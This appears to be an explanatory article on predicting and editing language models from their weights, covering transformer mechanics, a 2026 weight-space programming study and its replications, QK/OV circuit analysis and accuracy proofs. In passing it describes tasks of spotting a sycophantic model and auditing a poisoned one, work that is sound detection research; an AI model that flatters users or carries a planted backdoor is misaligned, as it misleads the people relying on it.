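# Predicting and steering language models from their weights

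## What it means to predict or steer a model from its weights

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The program's output depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. A large model has billions of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that these numbers determine whether a model answers with gibberish or fluent prose.

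People usually study a finished model by running it and change it by training it further. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each weight to reduce the model's error, then moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. Weight reading instead infers what a model does from its weights, without running it. A weight edit is a direct change to chosen weights, computed or written without ordinary gradient training.

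### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding, a table with one row of numbers per token, turns each token into a vector. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to.

A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head multiplies the vector at the current position by a query matrix Q and the vector at every position up to that point by a key matrix K. The dot product of query and key gives each of those positions a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into proportions aⱼ that sum to 1. The head then adds

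O · Σⱼ aⱼ V xⱼ

to the current position, where xⱼ is the vector at position j, the value matrix V picks out what to copy, and the output matrix O places it in the residual stream. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") comes next and transforms each position's vector x separately. In its simplest form it adds B · σ(A · x), where A and B are matrices and σ is a simple non-linear function. Each row of A, followed by σ, makes one neuron.

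After the last layer, a final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. (Similar normalisations sit inside the layers.) The output layer multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per token, which gives every token t in the vocabulary a score zₜ, its logit. The probabilities are

pₜ = exp(zₜ / T) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / T),

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the user picks. The software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. One such run is a forward pass.

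The embedding table, the matrices, the gains and the output layer are weights, which stay the same for every input. The residual vectors, the proportions aⱼ, the neurons' outputs and the logits are activations, which the model computes anew on each forward pass. Many authors call the aⱼ "attention weights", even though they are activations. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gives the dimensions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model whose weights anyone can download. The model has 24 layers, a residual vector of 1,024 numbers, 3,584 neurons in each MLP layer and 752,393,024 weights in all. Its output layer reuses the embedding table, and three layers in every four replace the attention described above with a variant that needs less computation.

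### Identifying, predicting, editing

Someone who has looked at a frozen model, one that is no longer being trained, might make any of three claims. The weakest is identification, or knowing what the developers trained the model to do. A stronger claim is prediction, or knowing how the model will respond to a given input, where the response means its next-token probabilities and the text generated from them. The strongest is controlled editing, or changing the weights and knowing both the intended effect and the side effects in advance. For example, someone might know that a network plays Pong but not which way it will move the paddle in a particular position. Someone who can predict that move may still not know what the network will do in every other position after forty weights are changed.

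In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) points out that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify what it does on all possible inputs, and asks why people do not simply learn a function from weights to interpretations. But this specification guarantees only that a forward pass has a definite result. Generated text also depends on the temperature and the format of the prompt.

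Identification depends partly on a model's history, which the weights may not record. For example, an image classifier's fifth output is a column of numbers that doesn't include the name of the class. A correct name can also come from something other than the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, points out that a network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs already looks like a classifier for CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, before anyone reads its weights.

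A model's output can be calculated from its weights by running the model. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, this takes very roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, or about 750 million multiplications per token. The weights determine the output in the same sense that the digits of a large number determine its prime factors, which nobody can find just by looking at the digits. Ahmed proposes the most direct test of prediction from weights, which is to give the reader a network and one concrete input and ask for the exact logits. Ahmed did not run the test, and concedes that there may be no reader, human or machine, who can work through about 125,000 weights in a single answer without a calculator. A reader with a Python interpreter could pass easily by executing the forward pass. In that case, a more useful prediction would cover many inputs at once, such as "this head copies whatever came after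 the last occurrence of the current token".

Controlled editing is harder because it concerns every input. Most weights take part in processing every token, so a change meant for one case also affects others. Trained networks also store more features than a layer has dimensions, in overlapping directions (superposition), which makes it hard to find a change that affects only one feature. An editor can measure a change's effect on any chosen input but cannot test every input, and no general shortcut is known. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that finding the input that maximises an MLP's output is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. The post adds that a general method may not be necessary in practice, and it distinguishes networks produced by ordinary training from those designed by an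 adversary. The hardness result is therefore a reason to doubt guarantees for arbitrary networks, but we can infer little from it about any particular trained network.

### The November 2026 study and its replications

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), published a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest large model, the weights of other networks and asked it in plain language to read, edit or write them. They call this weight-space programming. In the first four of eight experiments, Astra had to name the games that small networks play, the shapes that small image generators draw, and the language the team had trained a text model on, and to pick out the sycophant (a model that agrees with whatever its user suggests) from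 a pair. It also had to repair a driving policy and improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics, where the reported score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the last two, it had to write networks from scratch that play arcade games and Go. The team calls the results early and has released its logs. According to Hindustan Times, Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher outside the team, thinks the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training had included earlier human-led experiments of the same kind.

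*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day sprint that a team at the Alan Turing Institute began the day after the post appeared. The team repeated the experiments on writing game-playing networks and on naming games and shapes, using Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a range of older and openly downloadable models. To make the tasks harder to answer from memory, they asked for networks that play Breakout mirrored or upside down, and they trained their own policies on three more games, two of which were variants they had designed. They also asked for the same policy as a Python program, to distinguish a model that does not know how to play from one that cannot put its strategy into weights. For auditing, they placed plain-text weights of small language models in a folder, told the agent that one model was poisoned,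 and let it open files but not run code. Most conditions had one to five runs. Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote most of the sprint's code, and the team notes that nobody has independently reviewed it.

Kundu, at the Indian research institute TCG CREST, covered all eight original experiments with ten of his own, using Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Astra. For seven of the eight, he trained new subject networks in different environments. For example, his Atari policies receive the console's 128 bytes of memory, while the original's game networks received a grid, so each first-layer weight corresponded to a known square. Only the last experiment uses the same subject as the original, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Most probes had three to five attempts per network, and the project took 193 runs and $83.38 in fees. Because the model, networks and environments all changed together, a difference from the original could have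 several causes, and Kundu declines to rank the two models.

### How much access, and what counts as retraining

Reports on this work often say "from the weights" for quite different arrangements.

| Access | What the reader or editor may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as plain text | Look at the printed numbers and reply | Kundu's Atari policies, 13,586 weights in a prompt of about 36,500 tokens |
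| Weights plus code | Multiply, decompose and compare the matrices in Python, without feeding the network any input | Kundu's character-level text models, with embedding and output layer removed |
| Limited forward passes | Run the network a set number of times and see the results | Qwen3.5-0.8B with 10, 25 or 50 "passes" |
| Gradients | Compute in which direction each weight should move to reduce an error | Ordinary training |

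The original post mixes these levels. Goworek and colleagues cite a critique by Matthew Honnibal, who counts only three experiments that work from raw weights alone, while every language-model experiment used Python and the Qwen experiment also used forward passes.

The word "pass" can also mislead, because in Kundu's version of the Qwen experiment one pass covers a batch of 64 practice problems. The tool answers each problem with both the original and the edited weights, using up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Fifty passes therefore allow 3,200 problems and up to 210 million generated tokens, each of which takes a forward pass in the strict sense. The tool also returns averaged activations from each layer, which Kundu added deliberately, and Kundu says that any finding made with those averages is not a finding from weights alone.

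Using plain text, code or forward passes counts as working "without retraining" in the usual sense, because nobody updates the weights by following a gradient. Inspecting gradients or using them to choose a target for an edit isn't retraining either, but repeatedly adjusting the weights along them is. The phrase excludes less than it seems to. The Russian business outlet Инк reports the original authors' reminder that avoiding fine-tuning does not rule out computation, tests and feedback. Someone can even optimise a network with forward passes alone, by nudging the weights at random, running the model and keeping the changes that help. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) removes the language model and edits weights with a fixed algorithm that uses only forward passes. Kundu's rules prohibit search loops over the weights in the experiments with a budget of runs,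 and the benchmark in *WeightBench* (2026) audits compute and caps the size of edits so that brute-force trial and error cannot pass for programming. An edit found by search may work perfectly well but, as Ahmed argues, it is not evidence that the editor understood the weights.

### Different weights, same function

A reader of weights faces a further difficulty, which is that many different lists of numbers describe the same network. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise:

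y = 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 1·ReLU(4x₁ + x₂).

For the input (3, 1) the neurons give 1 and 13, so y = 3 + 13 = 16. Now swap the two neurons, and multiply the incoming weights of the one that started out first by 10 while dividing its outgoing weight by 10:

y = 1·ReLU(4x₁ + x₂) + 0.3·ReLU(10x₁ − 20x₂).

The neurons now give 13 and 10, and y = 13 + 3 = 16 again. The two networks give the same output for every input, even though each of the six weight positions now holds a different value.

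Reordering the neurons in any hidden layer leaves the network's output unchanged, provided that each neuron's outgoing weights move along with its incoming ones. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ orderings. Whether rescaling also leaves the output unchanged depends on the non-linear function. It does for ReLU, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z), but tanh, which Kundu's game policies use, allows only sign flips. *Weight Space Representation* (2026) proves that LoRA adapters, the small add-on matrices many developers use to fine-tune models with less compute, have a reordering symmetry as well. A weight's position in the file therefore has no meaning by itself. Reordering preserves the weight topology (which parts connect to which, and how strongly) except for the neurons' labels. Rescaling changes the individual strengths too, so a reader has to look at combinations of weights that neither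 operation changes.

### Controls

A correct answer about a network is informative only if the reader could have got it wrong. Language models have extensive prior knowledge of popular games and datasets, so they may name a plausible one without using the weights. One check is to show the reader an untrained network of the same architecture, with its weights at their random starting values. Kundu's reading prompts always allow "untrained" as an answer, in the same words for every network. A reader that confidently names a task for an untrained network is guessing from prior knowledge.

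The shuffled control scrambles the numbers within each matrix of a trained network. This preserves the matrix sizes and the values but destroys the network's function, so a genuine reader's accuracy should fall to chance. Ahmed considers the control fairly weak evidence about how a reader works, since scrambling destroys the structure that any kind of reader would use. Sources disagree about whether the original study included such a control. Kundu lists none, while Goworek and colleagues describe one.

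In the permuted control, the experimenter reorders the hidden neurons consistently, as in the example above. The function stays the same (Kundu checked that no logit moved by more than 0.00001 on 4,096 random inputs for the game and control policies), so someone who is actually reading the weights should give the same answer. Kundu came to consider this test nearly trivial for Claude. A reader who only adds up how strongly each input feeds into the network will pass it, because the order of the neurons does not affect the sums. Ahmed's more demanding variant reorders the outputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier, moving the vehicle classes from outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. A reader who relies on remembering the dataset's standard order will misname those outputs, but tracing visual features through the network could still reveal which ones are vehicles.

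Edits should be tested on cases that the editor never saw. Kundu scores repaired policies on 1,024 new episodes, and scores edits to Qwen on test problems outside the practice pool. He also tests instruction-following, which can reveal some damage outside mathematics, but only the kind that the test measures.

Fixing the grading rules beforehand keeps the experimenter from deciding afterwards what counts as success. Under Kundu's rule for the Atari experiment, Claude has read a game if it gives the correct name in at least three of five attempts and gives that same name in no more than five of the fifteen attempts on the other three networks, so a reader who always answers "Breakout" fails. Kundu acknowledges that such rules can't fix a badly designed task. Where Claude could run code, Kundu also searched the transcripts for suspicious cells and read those by hand to check for forbidden forward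 passes.

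## Finding copying heads by multiplying weight matrices

An attention head's weight matrices can be multiplied in pairs to give two products that stay the same however someone writes the network down. Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked them out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A person can sometimes use these products to predict, without running the model, which positions a head will attend to and what it will write.

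### The QK and OV products

For a head at position i, the attention score of an earlier position j is the dot product of query and key (divided by a constant that depends on the size of the head):

(Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ.

Q and K affect the score only through QᵀK, the query-key or QK product. Multiplying Q by an invertible matrix M, and K by the transposed inverse of M, can change every number in both matrices but leaves QᵀK the same. Similarly, O and V affect the head's output only through the output-value or OV product, because the output O · Σⱼ aⱼ V xⱼ equals Σⱼ aⱼ (OV) xⱼ.

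The QK product predicts where a head attends, and the OV product predicts what it writes. Both act on residual vectors, which are hard for people to interpret, so Elhage and colleagues use the embedding table and the output layer to express them in terms of tokens. Let eₛ be the embedding of token s and uₜ be the output layer's row for token t. In a model with a single layer of heads and no MLP, eₛᵀ(QᵀK)eₜ is the attention score from the current token s to an earlier token t, and uₜᵀ(OV)eₛ is the change in the logit of t when the head puts all its attention on s. Calculating these values for every pair of tokens gives two tables, each with one row and one column per vocabulary item.

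A vocabulary of three tokens is small enough to work through by hand. Let the embeddings be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), and let the output layer reuse them. Give the head these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

V = [0 1; 2 0], O = [0 1; 2 0], QᵀK = [−3 0; 0 −1].

V turns (x, y) into (y, 2x), and so does O, and neither looks like a copying operation. Their product is OV = [2 0; 0 2], which simply doubles whatever vector the head attends to. Combining it with the embeddings gives the OV table:

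| Token attended to | Change in logit of A | Change in logit of B | Change in logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| C | −2 | −2 | +4 |

Suppose the text is "A B C" and the head is working at the last position. The QK product gives the three positions scores of 3, 1 and −4, which the softmax turns into proportions of 0.880, 0.119 and 0.001. The head weights the rows of the table by these proportions, which changes the logits of A, B and C by +1.76, +0.24 and −2.00. Without the head, the residual stream at the last position would hold only the embedding of C, so the logits would be −1, −1 and 2, and A would have a probability of 4.5%. The head raises that probability to 59%. Both the head's attention to mostly A and the increase in A's logit follow from the products.

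A head whose OV table has large positive numbers on the diagonal is a copying head. A table for a real vocabulary is too big to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it doesn't turn. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. They aren't conclusive, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which can be positive even when some of those entries are negative.

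### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

A copying head needs a way to select what to copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which use repetition to do this. If a text contains "Marlow nodded" and "Marlow" appears again later, an induction head raises the logit of "nodded".

To do so, the head has to attend from the second "Marlow" to the earlier "nodded". The embedding of "nodded" doesn't record which word came before it, so a single layer of heads can't find the match this way. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and writes information about that token into the current vector. The vector at "nodded" then holds both the token itself and a trace of "Marlow". In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "Marlow", and its K matrix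 picks up the trace, so the key at "nodded" matches the query. The head's OV product then copies "nodded" to the current position.

The algebra shows where to look for this in the weights. Suppose head 1 puts all its attention on the previous position, so that it adds O₁V₁xⱼ₋₁ to the vector at position j. Head 2, in a later layer, then computes the score

xᵢᵀ(Q₂ᵀK₂)(xⱼ + O₁V₁xⱼ₋₁) = xᵢᵀ(Q₂ᵀK₂)xⱼ + xᵢᵀ(Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁)xⱼ₋₁.

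The last term compares the current token with the token before position j. If head 2 is an induction head, the matrix Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁ gives a high score when those two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of head 1 enters head 2 through its keys. (It can also enter through the queries or the values, which gives similar products.)

To find such pairs, they calculate a composition score,

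‖Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁‖ / (‖Q₂ᵀK₂‖ · ‖O₁V₁‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when head 1 writes in the directions that head 2's keys respond to. Two unrelated heads don't score zero, however. If their directions are random, the score is about 1/√d, where d is the length of the residual vector, or 0.05 for d = 384. Two heads with 64 dimensions each, which match perfectly and weight all their dimensions equally, score only 1/√64 = 0.125. A raw score therefore means little until someone compares it with the scores of random matrices.

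A high score shows that head 2 can pick up what head 1 writes, but not that the pair does induction. Showing induction also requires checking that head 1 attends to the previous position, that the combined matrix favours identical tokens, and that head 2 copies. These checks are all calculations on fixed weights. A model with four layers of six heads has 216 pairs of heads in different layers, so a program can check them all quickly.

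### Reading every weight as a list of words

Elhage and colleagues applied their tables to models with at most two layers and no MLPs. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to all the weight matrices of full transformers. Earlier work had found that multiplying a residual vector from any layer by the output layer's matrix, as if the model ended there, often gives sensible words. The same should then hold for any weight vector that writes to the residual stream or responds to it. Multiplying such a vector by the output matrix gives each vocabulary item a score, and a person can then read the highest-scoring items.

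For GPT-2 medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the method ranks "July", "February", "January" and "November" near the top of the list for one MLP vector in layer 21. For attention heads it gives pairs of words. A head in layer 18 pairs "Anne" and "Elizabeth" with "woman" and "women", and a head in layer 0 pairs "East" with "Middle" and "al" with "et". The method needs no forward passes, so these results do not depend on the choice of test sentences.

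The method has a weaker mathematical basis than the products it extends. Translating a weight matrix into vocabulary space without loss requires an exact inverse of the embedding table, but Dar and colleagues found that the standard inverse picks out top words poorly. They used the transposed table instead because it worked in practice, and they left out normalisation and biases (constants that a layer adds). They also chose the published heads by hand from the model's 384. Each MLP neuron has one vector that determines what activates it and another that it writes. For about 5% of neurons, the two vectors' lists of 100 top words overlap by at least 15%, which gives a rough measure of how often the lists are coherent. The published example neurons come from this 5%, so they are poor evidence about the rest.

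A better test of the vocabulary view is whether someone can build something with it. Dar and colleagues took a classifier trained to judge film reviews, translated its weights through the shared vocabulary, and attached them to a different model that had only had general training. In 30% of cases, the combined model judged reviews with 70% accuracy without further training, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that the vocabulary is a common language for weights, though most cases fell short of that accuracy.

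### Claude as the reader

Kundu tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 would carry out the QK and OV analysis if nobody suggested it. He trained three character-level transformers, each with four layers of six heads and a residual vector of 384 numbers. One learned from the Python standard library, one from Japanese literature in Latin letters (romaji), and one from English Wikipedia, with about 30 MB of text for each. He then removed the token embeddings, the position embeddings, the final normalisation and the output layer. This left 7,097,856 weights in 64 arrays with neutral names. Nothing in them records which character is which, so vocabulary lists like Dar's were impossible.

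Claude could analyse the arrays in Python with up to 40 tool calls, but could not run any layer on any input, even a random vector. It had to name the training language, with no list of candidates, and find the induction heads and the previous-token heads. To establish the correct answers, Kundu ran the complete models on random strings of characters repeated twice. A head's induction score was the proportion of its attention that went from each character in the second copy to the character after its first occurrence. Each model had exactly one head above his threshold of 0.3: head 3.1 in the Python model, 3.2 in the romaji model and 3.3 in the English one (layer first, then head, both counted from zero).

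Claude included the right head in all 15 runs, five per model, but it usually named several heads, which made including the right one easier. Its most common answer for the Python model listed four of the six heads in the last layer. Someone who knew only that induction heads tend to sit in late layers, and who picked four of those six at random, would include the right one two-thirds of the time.

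The ranking is stronger evidence, because in every run, every head that Claude named had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out (an AUC of 1.00, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen named head outscores a randomly chosen unnamed one). Claude's most common answers were exactly the top four of the last layer's six heads in the Python model, the top one in the romaji model and the top three in the English model. Random picks of those sizes would get all three right about once in 1,800 tries. The extra heads that Claude named scored only 0.03 to 0.19, so they counted as errors under Kundu's threshold, and the average F1 score (which combines the share of named heads that are correct with the share of correct heads that are named) was 0.70.

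Claude used the same method in all 15 runs. It formed the QK and OV products for each head, often including the gains from the normalisation layers, and looked at their eigenvalues. It also calculated composition scores and compared them with those of random matrices. Even without the embeddings, it separated the directions in the residual stream that carry characters from those that carry positions. If a model represents positions as points around a circle, a head that always attends a fixed distance back has a QK product that rotates that circle. The angle of rotation is the distance multiplied by the angle between neighbouring positions. Kundu had removed the position embeddings that would give the angle between neighbours, so Claude could work out only how the distances of different heads compared.

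This made the previous-token heads harder to identify. Claude was right on the romaji and English models in 9 of 10 runs. In the Python model, one of the two previous-token heads was in layer 0, and Claude's choice among the layer-0 heads was partly a guess. The stronger one was head 2.0, with a measured score of 0.66. Claude never found that head because it had concluded that previous-token heads must be in layer 0, where someone following the textbook account of induction would look.

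When asked for the training language, Claude answered "English" in every run, with a stated confidence of 0.3 to 0.4. It estimated that the Python model used about 75 to 100 distinct characters and the other two used 26 to 38. It dismissed this clue, arguing that the numbers for Python fell off too gradually for source code, and it never considered romanised Japanese. Claude failed at identifying the training language but made correct predictions about particular heads because the two tasks need different information. An induction head does the same thing in any language, and removing the embeddings leaves its structure in place but removes the information that identifies the characters.

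GPT-6 Astra did better on the language question in the original study. According to Kundu, it saw the four middle blocks of three similar models, with about 7.2 million weights each, and named the language correctly in both attempts on each model. It also listed exactly the measured copying heads in all three. The two teams trained separate networks with different correct answers, so this doesn't show that Astra is the better reader. The original's Python model had three copying heads above its threshold, while Kundu's had only one, which made it easier to name too many for Kundu's model. Still, six correct languages out of six against five out of fifteen is a large difference, and differences in how the teams counted copying heads can't explain it.

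In both results, a model applied established interpretability methods rather than inventing a new way to read weights. Claude used the term "K-composition" in every run, and its calculations follow the 2021 framework closely, though it didn't name the paper. In Hindustan Times, Fazl Barez explained Astra's abilities by saying that its training probably covered earlier human-led experiments, and the same explanation would fit Claude. The new part is that nobody had to write the analysis code or decide which products to compute, and that the 15 runs cost about $21 in all. The missed head in layer 2 suggests that a reader who relies on the published pattern may overlook a network that departs from it.

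### Proving accuracy from the weights

Kundu could check Claude's answers by running the models on samples of text. A proof would be stronger, because it covers inputs nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers, a task called max-of-K. These transformers have one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The head is a copying head, with a QK product that favours larger numbers and an OV product that copies whatever the head attends to.

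The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, but the computation required grows exponentially with K, the number of numbers in each input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

A shorter proof uses the mechanism. Take a simplified version with invented numbers, which ignores positions and the last token's direct effect on the logits. Suppose that the largest number's attention score is at least 3 higher than the score of each of the other three. The head then puts at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻³) = 0.87 of its attention on the largest number. Suppose also that, according to the OV table, full attention on the largest number puts its logit at least 5 above every competitor, and full attention on any other number puts a competitor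 at most 10 above it. The correct logit then wins by at least

0.87 × 5 − 0.13 × 10 = 3.05,

and the proof has covered every input that meets the conditions. Checking the conditions requires going through two tables of 4,096 entries instead of running 16.8 million inputs.

This saving makes the bound less accurate. If the gap in attention scores is only 1, as it might be for 62 and 63, the guaranteed attention falls to 0.48 and the guaranteed margin becomes negative. The network may still answer correctly, but we have to count the input as a possible error. The calculation also assumes that the worst cases for attention and copying happen together, though perhaps no input has both. Splitting the inputs into more cases tightens the bound somewhat but makes the proof longer.

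Gross and colleagues made 102 such proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds. This suggests we could grade an explanation of a network by how short a proof it allows and how close the proof's bound comes to the network's real accuracy.

The unexplained part of the weights limited these proofs. Approximating a QK product by a single direction for "size", for example, leaves a remainder with no known pattern. The proof must then either check the remainder entry by entry, which takes time, or assume the worst case, which is usually far from the truth. A hundred independent errors of +0.01 or −0.01 typically add up to about 0.1 in magnitude, but a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 1. These allowances compound when the proof multiplies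 several approximated matrices.

Two later papers from 2024 extended the approach to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their explanation led to proofs that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied an MLP inside a one-layer transformer that adds numbers and keeps the remainder. They showed that its neurons together approximate an integral, each contributing something like one rectangle under a curve, and used this to bound the MLP's behaviour without working through every input. Both papers improve on the 2024 starting point, but a threefold speed-up on a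 network this small is still far from a proof about a language model. For a model with GPT-2's vocabulary and 1,024-token context, the number of possible inputs has more than 4,800 digits. Most of those inputs also have no agreed right answer, so it isn't clear what a proof should establish.

### What goes wrong in full-size models

The tables predict a head's behaviour well only when little else affects it, and in a large model many other things do. After the softmax, for example, a position with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if there is one other position with a score of 0, but 2% if there are a thousand such positions. The entry in the QK table is the same in both cases, so the table can rank positions, but predicting how much attention each will get also requires the rest of the text. Kundu had a similar problem when he measured his correct answers. No head in the romaji or English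 model reached the induction threshold on random characters drawn uniformly. Heads reached it only when he drew characters at their frequencies in the training text. Whether a head counts as an induction head thus depends partly on the test text, which the weights don't contain.

Many newer models also rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position before taking the dot product. Each head then has a different QK product for every distance between two tokens, instead of a single product.

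Normalisation is a further complication, because the model divides the residual vector by its size, which depends on everything that earlier layers wrote. If the rest of the vector grows tenfold, a given head's contribution to the next layer shrinks to about a tenth. The learned gains are fixed, so a reader can include them in the products, as Claude did. The division is different for every input, so Elhage and colleagues and Dar and colleagues left it out.

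The MLP layers cause a deeper problem. The method splits the residual vector into a sum of contributions and follows each one separately, which doesn't work through a non-linear function. For example, ReLU(2 − 3) is 0, but ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) is 2. An MLP's effect on one head's output therefore depends on what the other heads have written at the same position. Kundu's character models do have MLPs, with 1,536 neurons in each layer, but Claude still ranked the induction heads correctly. This is probably because the residual stream also carries each head's output past the MLPs unchanged, so an early head and a late head can interact directly. Multiplying attention matrices will not reveal a behaviour that depends on what the MLPs compute.

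The number of heads is another difficulty. If the attention patterns are held fixed and the MLPs are left out, information can pass through each layer either along the residual stream or through one of the heads. Kundu's models have 7⁴ = 2,401 such paths. GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers of 16 heads, has 17²⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Each path has its own matrix product, and although any one product can be calculated, there are too many to calculate them all. Superposition makes it harder to choose among them, because two heads that use overlapping directions for unrelated features can have a high composition score without doing anything useful together. Many small contributions can also add up to more than the largest one, so a prediction based only on the strongest paths may be wrong.

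## Reading game-playing networks, trained and written

Networks that play simple games allow a comparison that is much harder to make with language models. Researchers can train one network to play Breakout, have a language model write the weights of another with the same architecture, and compare how well a reader understands each. Most of these networks have about 20,000 weights or fewer, so a whole network fits into a prompt and controls such as shuffling take very little compute.

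### Naming the game

In the original study, each network receives the board as several 10 × 10 grids, called channels. One channel shows where the player's agent is, and others show moving objects, reward targets and obstacles. A cell holds 1 if something is there and 0 if not. Two hidden layers of 32 units turn these inputs into a score for each possible move. The team trained the networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The network plays the game many times, and PPO uses gradients to make the moves that worked well more likely.

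Goworek and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of the networks for Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, three times each. Each model named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the team shuffled the weights. The prompt labels the channels but doesn't name the game, and it looks the same for a shuffled network, so the answers must have come from the weights.

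When weaker models guess on this task, they often give the same answer for most networks. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for 7 of 8 networks with shuffled weights, with a median confidence of 80%. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model could read one of the original examples. Goworek and colleagues tested the same model and found that it was right in 50 of 132 attempts (38%), compared with 17 of 116 (15%) on shuffled weights. The model does get some information from the weights, but a single success is weak evidence of how reliably it can do so.

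### What a heatmap shows

People can also identify these games from the weights. In a blog post that Goworek and colleagues cite, Sean Goedecke used a few lines of Python to turn the first layer into a heatmap. For each cell of each channel, the program squares the 32 weights leaving that input, sums them and takes the square root. In the agent channel, Breakout's paddle appears as a line of large values along the bottom, and Pong's as a vertical line. Pac-Man's maze is recognisable from its corridors, and Freeway's chicken appears as a vertical strip.

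The picture is a by-product of gradient training. The gradient for the weight from input i to hidden unit j is

xᵢ · δⱼ,

where xᵢ is the input's value and δⱼ is how much the error changes when the unit's total input changes. If nothing ever appears in a cell during training, xᵢ is always 0, so the gradient is 0 and the weight keeps its small initial value. The heatmap is therefore close to a record of where objects appeared while the network was learning.

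This makes the 12 out of 12 less impressive than it sounds. A reader who knows a few arcade games can see a movable object confined to the bottom row and answer "Breakout" without working out when the network moves the paddle. The usual controls don't rule this out, because shuffling destroys the heatmap along with everything else, and reordering the hidden units leaves the heatmap unchanged.

The three games that Goworek and colleagues added test whether a reader can work out more than the layout. In the first, Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "no-op", the action that normally does nothing. In the second, a reversed Space Invaders, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. In the third, a shooting game, the player is stuck on the middle row and uses "up" and "down" to fire at targets above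 and below. A missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player.

Astra recovered the layout in all three of its attempts at each game. For Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes in a three-by-three grid and named the game every time. An earlier network with much less training used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six and called the game a treasure hunt, which is good evidence that it was reading that particular network.

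Astra did much worse on the mechanics. It described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and the whacking action as one that the network avoids. It described the asteroid game almost perfectly as a descent through moving hazards to a moving target, but all three times it called the game Frogger and missed that the ship fires the hazards. On the shooting game, Astra inferred in one of three attempts that "up" and "down" must fire at something, because the player never leaves its row and yet both actions have strong, specialised weights. That inference goes beyond the heatmap, and Astra gave it 64% confidence. It missed the wrapping shots in every attempt.

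Some of what Astra missed may not be in the weights. A network has to dodge a bullet, but it doesn't need to represent who fired it. Missing the whacking action, however, is a failure to predict the network's behaviour, because the network itself chooses "no-op" next to a mole.

### Inputs without a picture

Kundu's Atari networks offer no such picture, because the order of the console's 128 memory bytes is unrelated to positions on the screen. The networks for every game also choose among the same 18 actions. Claude Opus 5.5 named the game correctly in 14 of 20 attempts. It identified Pong and Freeway in all five attempts each, Breakout in four of five, and Ms. Pac-Man in none.

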